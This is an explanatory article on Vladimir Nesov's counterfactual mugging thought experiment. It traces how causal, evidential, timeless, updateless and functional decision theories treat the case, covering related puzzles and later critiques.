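# Counterfactual Mugging: Vladimir Nesov's 2009 Thought Experiment and Its Re-examinations

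## What is counterfactual mugging, and why is it hard?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Vladimir Nesov posted it as *Counterfactual Mugging* in March 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In it, an agent learns of a bet on a coin toss only after losing, when the bet looks worthless, though it would have looked excellent before the toss. Decision theorists use the case to distinguish theories that judge an act by what the agent knows now from theories that judge it as part of a plan the agent would have made earlier.

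### The problem and its two valuations

Omega, an honest and perfectly accurate predictor, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. It had decided to ask you for $100 if the coin landed tails, which it did. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Do you pay?

Consider the matter ex ante, that is, from before the toss, with both branches still possible. Someone who pays when asked loses $100 on tails and collects $10,000 on heads, so paying is worth

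0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

Someone who refuses exchanges no money with Omega whichever way the coin lands, so refusing is worth $0. Once the coin has landed tails, refusing is still worth $0 and paying is worth −$100, because heads did not come up and nothing you do can get you the $10,000.

Both valuations come from the same formula. If p is the probability of heads, paying is worth $10,000 × p − $100 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth nothing. Paying is therefore worth $4,950 at p = 0.5 and −$100 at p = 0. It breaks even at p = 1/101, just under one percent, so the exact stakes hardly matter, and the dispute is over which p the agent should use.

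The probability an agent holds before an observation is its prior, here 0.5. Updating means replacing the prior with the probability conditional on what the agent has observed. Omega never asks for money after heads, so Bayes's theorem gives

P(heads | asked) = P(asked | heads) × P(heads) / P(asked) = 0 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.

Almost everyone thinks you should update on evidence. Before the coin toss, agreeing to pay if you lose is worth $4,950 on average, but once you update on having lost, you are being asked to give money away for nothing in return.

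Later writers often change the details. In Nesov's version, Omega asks for $100 if the coin lands tails. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, a July 2009 post, LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has Omega ask for $1,000 if it lands heads.

### What the stipulations rule out

Nesov anticipated most of the ordinary reasons to pay or refuse that people tend to look for when they first meet the problem. Everyone knows that Omega is honest, with "no word-twisting", and that it really would have paid on heads, so you can't refuse on the grounds that the story sounds like a con. Omega can also, by assumption, compute exactly what you would have done, so you can't object that it has no way of knowing.

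The thought experiment also rules out the easy reasons for paying. Your decision affects nothing else in reality, so giving up the $100 earns you no goodwill or reputation. The deal is unique, and you will never see Omega again. If Omega came back every week, paying would be ordinary prudence, because someone who always paid would come out about $495,000 ahead on average over a hundred tosses, and paying today could help to earn next week's prize.

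A reader's comment under Nesov's post shows how easily an analogy can reintroduce such reasons. A lottery firm comes to your street with its last two tickets, priced at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Bob wants his $100 back. Several readers thought you owe it to him. Others replied that repaying $100 is a sensible investment in a long friendship, and that Bob might have given you the winnings even if you were unwilling to repay him for a losing ticket. Both criticisms of the analogy seem right to me, so a willingness to repay Bob is weak evidence about whether you should pay Omega.

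Nesov also rules out precommitment, meaning any step taken beforehand that binds your later choice. With advance notice, you could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you ever refuse Omega. After tails, you would then have to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, and paying Omega would be the right choice under every theory. In Nesov's problem, you learn about the game and the result of the toss at the same time, so you have no chance to sign such a contract.

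In a postscript, Nesov makes the coin deterministic to rule out an argument from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If the coin toss were a quantum event, half of the branches would contain a version of you receiving $10,000, and anyone who cares about those versions would have a plain reason to pay. Nesov's coin instead lands tails in all but a negligible share of branches, so the 0.5 in the calculation describes only your ignorance before the toss.

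The calculation also requires Omega to have set the terms before tossing the coin, a condition Yudkowsky makes explicit in his version. If Omega had foreseen tails and offered the bet for that reason, the bet would have been worth −$100 from the start.

### Why causal and evidential decision theory both refuse

The two standard theories of rational choice both tell you to keep your money. Each is a form of expected utility theory, on which an agent scores an act by adding up the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and then takes the act with the highest score. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and in these puzzles a dollar usually stands for one unit of it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the score of an act a as

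EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ),

where the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, U gives their utilities and x is everything the agent has observed. The term with the hooked arrow is the probability that outcome oⱼ would come about if the agent did a after observing x. The theories disagree about how to interpret that "if".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats it as ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks which act would be the best news to learn it had performed:

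EDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a).

Here V is the utility of the outcome and E is its expected value. Causal decision theory (CDT) asks instead what the act would bring about:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. It means setting the act to *a* directly, recomputing whatever the act causes, and leaving everything else unchanged.

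In counterfactual mugging, the observation x is "the coin landed tails and Omega is asking for $100". Given x, an EDT agent expects −$100 from paying and $0 from refusing. A CDT agent expects the same, since paying has no effect on the coin. The $10,000 appears in neither calculation because both formulas condition on x, and the probability of heads given x is zero. Theories that update on observations in this way before evaluating acts are called "updateful".

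### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

Predictors had troubled decision theorists long before Nesov. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a transparent box A holds $1,000 and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only B. A predictor has already put the million in B if and only if it predicted that you would take only B. The predictor got the name Omega in Yudkowsky's retelling, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where it is a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right in all 100 cases observed so far.

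CDT and EDT recommend different choices here. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent expects $990,000 from taking only B and $11,000 from taking both boxes, so it takes only B. A CDT agent reasons that the contents of B are already fixed, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the chance that B is full. It therefore takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is closer to Nesov's case. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares set the cost of dying at $1,000,000. Once safe in the city, a CDT agent refuses to pay because it has nothing more to gain by paying. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows it is safe, and learning that it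 had paid would only be bad news. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

So the hitchhiker, like the person facing Omega, has to pay after the uncertainty has gone. The cases still differ in who ends up better off, as the payoffs show if the predictions are accurate:

| Problem | Result for someone who complies | Result for someone who refuses |
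|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | alive, $1,000 poorer | dead in the desert |
| Counterfactual mugging, tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Counterfactual mugging, heads | $10,000 | $0 |

People who take only box B in Newcomb's problem get the million, and hitchhikers who pay survive. In counterfactual mugging, however, someone who pays Omega after the coin lands tails is $100 poorer than someone who refuses, and the gain would have come only if the coin had landed heads.

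Abram Demski names this difference in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. Updateless reasoning means choosing by the prior and sticking to that choice whatever one observes. Demski calls a case "all-upside" when this leaves the agent better off in the situation it is in, and "mixed-upside" when the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist. Counterfactual mugging is his example of a mixed-upside case. He writes that the claim that paying has the higher expected value there "depends entirely on one's prior".

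One reader objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both kinds of case, since someone already in the city would keep $1,000 by refusing to pay. The reader argued that the cases differ in whether your choice can undo the situation you are in. People disposed to cheat the driver hardly ever reach the city, whereas people disposed to refuse Omega meet it on tails just as often as payers do. Demski accepted the point and said that an all-upside commitment rules out possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble.

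Demski also notes that one can construct theories that handle the all-upside cases but not the mixed ones, so you can take one box, pay the driver and still refuse Omega without contradicting yourself. Updateless decision theory, which selects the policy that is best according to the prior, takes one box and pays both the driver and Omega, but its success in the hitchhiker case is not enough to show that it is right about Omega.

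### Earlier cases and the question of winning

The problem's structure is older than Nesov's post. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* cites a 2007 report in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described an idea of Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. The traveller can give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller would have given a penny had they met a beggar instead. Von Korff proposed that an agent should plan all its future decisions to maximise expected utility as judged now, and then stick to that plan. Such an agent gives the penny. Easwaran thought this was very odd behaviour for a self-interested person who has already met the beggar, but also the best overall plan when judged beforehand.

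The beggar corresponds to tails and the god to heads, and the condition on the reward is the same as Omega's. But Korff's traveller walks the road every day and knows its rules. Givers grow richer over time, and Korff remarked that if this were the only way to get food, people would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread. Nesov's agent gets one toss and no warning, which removes the most natural explanation of why giving makes sense.

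Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* contains another related problem, and Yudkowsky at first credited counterfactual mugging itself to Drescher, then corrected this. In Drescher's dilemma, box B is transparent, and it holds the million only if Omega predicts that you will take B alone whether it looks full or empty. Someone who finds B empty and still leaves the $1,000 behind gets nothing, for the sake of a case that did not arise. Omega errs only 1% of the time in this dilemma, so a committed one-boxer would rarely face that sacrifice, whereas someone who would pay in Nesov's version faces it half the time.

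A common argument on LessWrong for taking one box in Newcomb's problem was that rational agents should "win", and that a theory whose followers reliably end up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 must be wrong. Counting the money afterwards shows that one-boxers do better. With Omega's coin, the comparison depends on which people are counted. If a thousand people each face the toss once, those who would pay average about $4,950 and those who would refuse average nothing. But among the people whose coin landed tails, every refuser has $100 more than every payer. Nesov closed the main text of the post by asking whether giving up the $100 for a benefit that is only counterfactual is "an example of winning".

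## How did the problem shape updateless decision theory and MIRI's research?

Yudkowsky thought it was obvious that you should pay Omega, but he had no theory that recommended paying. In July 2009, someone on a summer project at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on the safety of advanced AI, asked whether it had a research problem that could be split off and handed over. Yudkowsky replied with the post *Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of unsolved problems that began with counterfactual mugging. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and much of its work on decision theory grew out of the answers to that post.

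### Why timeless decision theory refuses

Yudkowsky's theory at the time was timeless decision theory (TDT), which modifies CDT. A CDT agent imagines changing its physical act and whatever that act causes. TDT instead has the agent imagine changing the output of the computation that produces the act, and everything else that depends on that output, including an accurate prediction of it. This is enough to solve Newcomb's problem, because if the computation outputs "take only B", the predictor will have foreseen that and filled box B.

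In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an August 2009 post, Yudkowsky scores each output by setting the computation's node in a causal graph to that output and working out what follows, given what the agent knows. In the notation used above for CDT, this is roughly

TDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(TDT's output = a), OBS = x).

The theory still conditions on x, which here includes the coin having landed tails. Setting the output to "pay" changes Omega's prediction, but Omega only acts on that prediction after heads. The coin doesn't depend on the computation, so it stays on tails, and a TDT agent expects −$100 from paying and $0 from refusing.

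Yudkowsky counted Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT does solve, although the hitchhiker also knows the outcome before deciding whether to pay. The problems seem to differ because the hitchhiker reaches the city only if the driver predicts payment. An agent that imagines its computation outputting "refuse" can therefore imagine itself still in the desert, whereas no output could have made the coin land heads. Yudkowsky wanted to decide "as if" the result of the toss were unknown, but had no general algorithm for doing so.

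### Wei Dai's proposal

Nesov had been arguing for months in favor of deciding without updating, and had designed the mugging to show where doing so helps. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and LessWrong contributor, credited Nesov with the solution and turned it into an algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted in August 2009. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

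Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the universe as a program that calls S at some point. S doesn't know which program the universe is, so it starts with a probability for each candidate and never changes those probabilities. Given X, it works out how each program would run for each possible Y, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility.

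Dai writes the mugging as a short program. With heads and tails swapped to match Nesov's version, it runs as follows:

1. The agent's balance starts at $100.
2. If the coin lands tails, the program calls S with the input "tails", and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100".
3. If the coin lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100".

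S's output on a single input therefore affects both runs of the program. If S pays, the final balances are $0 after tails and $10,100 after heads, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the balance is $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, the same amount that paying was worth before the toss.

One can state the rule more simply by leaving out the programs. Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, and let π be a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to every situation in which the agent might have to choose. Then

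UDT: choose the π that maximises Σ P(w) · U(outcome of π in world w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. The mugging has two worlds, each with probability 0.5, and one situation that calls for a choice, namely Omega's request. That leaves two policies. "Pay when asked" scores 4,950, as in the ex ante calculation, and "refuse when asked" scores 0. Nothing in the formula marks tails as the world the agent is actually in, so the agent gets the same answer if it repeats the calculation after Omega's request.

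### How an agent can use evidence without updating

In most situations, a UDT agent responds to evidence just as an updating agent would. For any observation x, the sum in the formula can be split into the worlds where the agent observes x and the worlds where it doesn't. The agent's action after observing x normally affects only the first group, so the second group contributes a constant that doesn't change which action is best. Dividing the first group's total by P(x) gives the expected utility conditional on x, which is what an updating agent maximises. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) makes the same point about the constant.

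The mugging is an exception because heads belongs to the second group, and Omega's payment there depends on what the agent does after tails.

Dai illustrates the ordinary case with an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. After a first red ball, that is 4/9, as Bayes's theorem would give. The agent's prior over the possible orders stays fixed, but the agent still responds to what it sees because its policy assigns different answers to different sequences of draws.

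Dai's original algorithm chose an output only for the input it had received, which causes trouble when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B and win a prize only if they choose differently. An agent that considers only what to do as number 1 has to guess what number 2 will do. It can avoid guessing by choosing a policy that covers both numbers, such as "A if 1, B if 2". Dai revised the algorithm to choose whole policies in February 2010, and the revised theory became known as UDT1.1. The revision makes no difference to the mugging, where only one input calls for a choice.

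### A similar theory in academic philosophy

The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached a similar theory from a different set of puzzles. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, at ever shorter intervals. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. No single piece can make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so Eve gains by accepting each one. She therefore accepts them all and ends up at −9.

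If Eve could bind herself in advance to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and avoid the penalty. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded in 2004 that such cases show only that the ability to bind oneself is useful, and are no objection to standard decision theory. Meacham rejects this defence, which would apply equally well to the mugging, since a CDT agent with advance notice could sign a contract to pay Omega.

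Under Meacham's alternative, cohesive decision theory, an agent should follow the comprehensive strategy that is best by its initial beliefs. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. In a later online discussion, one commenter called this basically the original UDT, and another replied that it lacks UDT's picture of the agent as an algorithm. Meacham's draft is dated 20 May 2009, almost three months before Dai's post, so the two probably arrived at their ideas independently.

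Academic philosophers have said little about cohesive decision theory. That may be partly because Meacham uses it mainly to rebut the claim that every decision rule leads to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves, and discusses its independent interest only in a footnote.

### What MIRI published

MIRI's best-known paper on decision theory, by Yudkowsky and Soares, doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, though it mentions both Dai and Meacham as having explored similar ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in two footnotes that they prefer a version of functional decision theory (FDT) that chooses policies, while the version in the paper chooses single actions, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

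FDT still recommends paying Omega, as its formula shows:

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

G is a graph of what depends on what, including logical dependence, such as that between a function and an accurate prediction of its output. The observation x appears only as an input to the function. An FDT agent uses x to determine which output to imagine varying, but doesn't update its beliefs about the world on x. When Omega asks for the money, the agent considers what would follow if FDT returned "pay" on that input, in a model where heads still has a probability of 0.5, so paying has an expected value of $4,950.

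The closest case in the paper involves blackmail. A blackmailer can run a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. An agent that would pay is always blackmailed and loses $1,000, while an agent that would refuse loses $900 on average. Under FDT, the agent should therefore refuse, even after the blackmail letter has arrived and the agent knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Refusing then costs $999,000 more than paying, and the policy of refusing is beneficial only in cases where no letter came. Anyone who accepts this accepts the kind of sacrifice that Omega asks for, on a much larger scale.

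FDT requires the agent to imagine a function returning a different output on the same input, which is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what would follow, and they assume that the agent already has the graph G. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of the paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act. That supposition involves no impossibility, since such agents could exist.

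### Two separate choices

The case for paying Omega doesn't depend on filling this gap. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two features that FDT combines. One is how the agent connects its choice to the rest of the world, which can be by conditional probability (evidential), physical causation (causal), or a broader notion of causation that includes logical dependence (functional). The other is whether the agent updates on its observations before choosing.

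Their graphs give each variable a second node, its mechanism, which determines how that variable behaves. The mechanism behind a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃, and an accurate prediction depends on D̃. Updateful theories evaluate D conditional on the observations, while updateless theories evaluate D̃ without conditioning on them. Both changes are needed for the agent to pay, because an agent that compared whole policies but used its probabilities after seeing tails would still give heads a probability of zero and refuse.

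The two features produce six theories. MacDermott and colleagues compare them on several problems, including two that distinguish them well. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put the million in B only if it predicted that you would take B alone when you saw it full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you and an exact copy of you each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each of you does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but you both do better if you both cooperate than if you both defect. MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss the mugging, so the last column below shows the result of applying their formulas to it.

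| Theory | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | take both | cooperate | refuse |
| CDT | take both | defect | refuse |
| Updateful FDT | take both | cooperate | refuse |
| Updateless EDT | take only B | cooperate | pay |
| Updateless CDT | take only B | defect | pay |
| FDT | take only B | cooperate | pay |

Counterfactual mugging separates updateful decision theories from updateless ones, but it does not help us choose between evidential, causal and functional reasoning. A causal decision theorist who is willing to stop updating can pay Omega without believing in logical causation.

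### Keeping a secret

In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they call equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses (1 − p)² if the card is High and p² if it is Low, so he does best by stating his true belief.

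Alice plays once and sees that her card is Low. If she shows it, Bob says p = 0 and she loses nothing, but if she hides it, she may lose money. Bob is good at predicting how Alice thinks, so if she is someone who shows Low cards, he will infer that any card she hides is High.

| Alice's policy | Loss if Low | Loss if High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show Low, hide High | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide both | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

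The Low card corresponds to tails, where Alice has to give up 25¢ by staying silent, and the High card to heads, where being someone who stays silent saves her 75¢. Bob plays Omega's part with no special powers beyond a good understanding of Alice. Her sacrifice lets her keep harmful secrets, which she couldn't do if she revealed every harmless one.

The odds matter less here than in Nesov's version. If both players know that the card is High with probability h, Alice loses h² on average by hiding both cards and h by showing Low cards. Hiding both is better for any probability between 0 and 1, since h² is then smaller than h. Paying Omega, by contrast, is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is above 1/101.

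Demski and Garrabrant call UDT an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but they doubt that realistic agents could follow it. The theory assumes that an agent's prior already covers every situation it might meet. But an agent smaller than its world has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, and its earlier self can't have chosen a policy for situations it never imagined.

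### Wei Dai's second thoughts

By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track, and had mostly stopped working on decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai writes that MIRI "perhaps mispositioned FDT" by presenting it as a clear advance. Dai suggests that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented this line of work as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised.

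The post lists seven open problems. One is that UDT doesn't accommodate indexical values, such as caring about yourself in particular. Such values bear on whether a person should pay Omega. Another is that humans can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should determine which other decisions are logically tied to theirs.

A third problem concerns a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. Randomly chosen pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma. The UDT agents cooperate because each is probably facing another UDT agent, while the CDT agents defect and do better. This is awkward for anyone who defends UDT by saying that its followers end up richer.

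In a comment added to cousin_it's post 13 years later, Dai describes a further difficulty. Suppose a UDT1.1 agent faces Newcomb's problem with far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can reason that the agent will simulate it, learn the prediction, and take both boxes regardless, so it leaves box B empty. UDT1.1 ignores the agent's observations when it evaluates policies, but it still updates on the agent's calculations. The obvious remedy is to stop updating on calculations too, but Dai considers it an open problem how to do this without running into other difficulties.

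## Is there a reason to pay once you know the coin landed tails?

A UDT agent pays Omega because it scores policies by their expected value under its prior. Someone who has just seen the coin land tails can still ask why they should score policies that way, since they know that refusing leaves them $100 better off.

One easy answer is to hedge. Suppose you give credence c to the ex ante valuation and 1 − c to the updated one, and treat the dollars in each as comparable. Paying is then worth $4,950 × c − $100 × (1 − c), which is positive once c exceeds about 2%. That may be a good enough reason to pay, but it doesn't show which valuation is correct.

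### You would have agreed beforehand

Before the toss, you would gladly have committed to paying. Chris Leong, a LessWrong contributor, objected in 2019 that this is true but irrelevant, because you made no such commitment. In Newcomb's problem, it is enough to act as if you had committed to taking one box, since a perfect predictor will have foreseen this and filled the box. Similarly, if you act after tails as if you had never committed to paying, it will turn out that you never had, and you keep your $100.

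Demski replied that people think about how to decide before they have to decide, so they should judge a decision procedure by the value they expect from it when they adopt it. Even an agent that now follows CDT or EDT will choose a procedure that pays in future muggings if it judges procedures this way. It won't switch back when Omega appears, because by then it will be judging by the new procedure. An EDT agent that instead judged procedures by their expected value within each situation it will face would keep EDT. Demski considers this circular, because any procedure would pass a test that used its own standard.

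Leong accepted the argument for future muggings but wanted a reason to pay in the present one. Payers do better on average only if the average includes the heads branch, and the dispute is over whether it should. Leong also gave a version with higher stakes, in which Omega wants to cut off your hand and would have saved your life on heads. You would be very tempted to keep the hand, and it is hard to see why a promise you never made should stop you. Demski answered that people do recognise such trades as fair. You might, for example, sacrifice a hand to save someone who would have taken the same risk for you. Leong replied that this won't persuade an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves.

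Demski also conceded that an agent can refuse muggings it already knew about when it adopted its procedure. The argument is therefore strong for people who have thought about such cases in advance and weak for someone who first hears of them from Omega. Nesov's conditions rule out any warning about this particular game but allow a general resolution made years earlier. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a July 2026 essay, urges readers to resolve immediately to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It describes keeping this resolution as loyalty to your past self and doesn't claim the resulting acts are rational in themselves.

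In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport examined when updateless agents would keep their own design. A decision procedure that would not choose to replace itself is called reflectively consistent. Their first theorem covers UDT1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, so self-modification is not rewarded or punished in itself. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and therefore has the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

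Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every choice, which leaves no later self for the agent to trust. The original UDT makes its choices one at a time, but it can fail to coordinate them, which can give it a reason to change itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, and it would gain by rewriting itself to press green.

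Their second theorem assumes that the agent faces no such traps. The third is more realistic, in that the agent knows its later choices will follow UDT but not what they will be. It still needs the strong assumptions that each self-modification can change only one response and that the agent does not underestimate the value of its unknown future choices. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

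All three theorems use the prior to evaluate self-modification. A CDT agent that learned of the game before the toss would fail this test, since it would want to bind itself to pay. But after tails, the same agent sees nothing to gain from becoming an agent that pays this request, so it too is content with its design. Reflective consistency is therefore a reason to pay only if you already accept that the choice should be judged from before the toss.

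### A game that refusers always lose

Leong and cousin_it independently found a symmetric version of the game, which Leong called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
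| Pay only on tails | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on heads | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |

Refusing saves you $100 now, whatever you would have done had the coin landed the other way. But if you reason that way however the coin lands, you always end up with nothing, while someone who consistently pays always gets $9,900. This comparison doesn't average over branches, so it avoids Leong's complaint about circularity. cousin_it could not think of a case where an agent that ignores its counterfactual selves is certain to do better. Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies, and that it is a mistake to consider only the possibilities that fit what you already know.

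But the payer in this game receives real money. You probably reason similarly on heads and tails, so your decision to pay is good evidence that Omega predicted payment on the other side. An updateful EDT agent that has seen tails will therefore pay if doing so raises the probability of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point, since $100 is 1% of $10,000, even if it doesn't care about anyone in the heads branch. Such an agent can consistently pay here and refuse in Nesov's version, where no prediction can earn it anything after tails.

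Leong accepted that paying in one game doesn't commit you to paying in the other, and suggested weakening the link between the two choices by having Omega ask for $200 on one side. This raises the threshold on that side, but only to two percentage points, so most agents who thought their choices were linked would still pay. The game is mainly a problem for updateful agents who treat their two choices as independent, as CDT agents do.

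cousin_it had another argument, in which the agent can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the mugging. Suppose a refuser bets X dollars on heads, and so wins X on heads and loses X on tails. A payer can bet X − $5,050 on heads, where a negative number means a bet on tails. The results are:

- On heads, the payer gets $10,000 + X − $5,050 = $4,950 + X.
- On tails, the payer gets $5,050 − X − $100 = $4,950 − X.

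A payer who bets $5,050 more on tails than the refuser does will finish $4,950 ahead of the refuser whichever way the coin lands. If the refuser doesn't bet at all, for example, the payer can bet $5,050 on tails and be sure of $4,950. Leong pointed out that this requires advance notice, which Nesov rules out. With notice, a CDT agent could also bind itself to pay and place the same bet. The side bet answers anyone who would refuse because the original gamble is risky, but it doesn't help someone who has already seen tails and placed no bet.

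### You may be the prediction

Perhaps you don't know that the coin landed tails. Suppose Omega predicts your choice by simulating in detail how you respond when asked for the money, and runs the simulation only after heads. When you are asked, you might be the real person after tails or the simulation after heads. If you treat these as equally likely, paying has an expected value of $4,950 to the real you, the same as before the toss, even after you update on being asked.

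Nesov's problem does not specify that Omega simulates anyone. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, notes that a predictor may not need anything like a copy of your reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tended to take two, a predictor could beat chance just by knowing where you came from. Omega has to be perfect, but it might deduce your answer without creating anyone who experiences the question. A reader suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person must itself be conscious, but that is a large assumption for the puzzle to depend on. Omega would also have to tell the simulation, falsely, that the coin had landed tails, which is hard to reconcile with its reputation for honesty.

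The simulation must also care about the real you, because it never receives the $10,000 itself. If you care only about your own money, paying gains you nothing if you are simulated and costs you $100 if you are real, so its expected value is −$50. One could reply that a rational agent would have modified itself beforehand so that its identical versions care about each other, but this repeats the precommitment argument.

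The same conflict between planning and updating arises without simulations in Psy-Kosh's problem, named after the LessWrong user who posed it. In one version, nine of ten people become "deciders" if a coin lands tails, and one does if it lands heads. If all the deciders say yes, a charity gets $1,000 on tails or $100 on heads. If they all say no, it gets $700 either way. Before the toss, the group should plan to say no, because the charity would get only $550 on average from yes. But someone who learns that they are a decider should think tails 90% likely, which raises the expected donation from yes to $910.

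A version from July 2026 brings this closer to the mugging. Ten identical copies of you share a bank account. With heads and tails swapped to match Nesov's version, nine copies get a green marble on tails and one gets a green marble on heads. Omega offers the holders a single joint payment, which takes $1 from the account on tails or adds $5 on heads. Accepting is worth

0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $5 = +$2

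before the toss, but for a copy that updates on its green marble, it is worth

0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $5 = −$0.40.

As the share of copies with green marbles rises towards 100% on tails and falls towards zero on heads, the value before the toss stays at $2, while the updated value falls towards −$1. At the limit, nobody gets a green marble if the coin lands heads, so Omega has to predict what you would have said, as it does in counterfactual mugging. Benja Fallenstein had already argued in *SUDT*, a post about a simplified updateless theory, that Psy-Kosh's problem is a type of counterfactual mugging.

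The connection makes updating look less obviously right, but an updateful agent can accept in the marble case and still update. The nine copies on tails decide jointly, so each could count only a ninth of the loss as its own. Accepting is then worth 0.9 × (−$1/9) + 0.1 × $5 = +$0.40, so the copy accepts. This works only if someone on heads is also asked. In Nesov's version nobody is, so an updateful agent can follow the plan in the marble case and still refuse Omega.

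### The right act and the right disposition

MacAskill proposes the principle of "guaranteed payoffs", under which an agent that knows for certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. After tails, you know both, so under this principle you should refuse to pay.

In MacAskill's own test case, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. FDT recommends Left, since agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. He thinks no plausible theory could recommend this.

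In a comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. In his view, we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, including those of outcomes that didn't occur.

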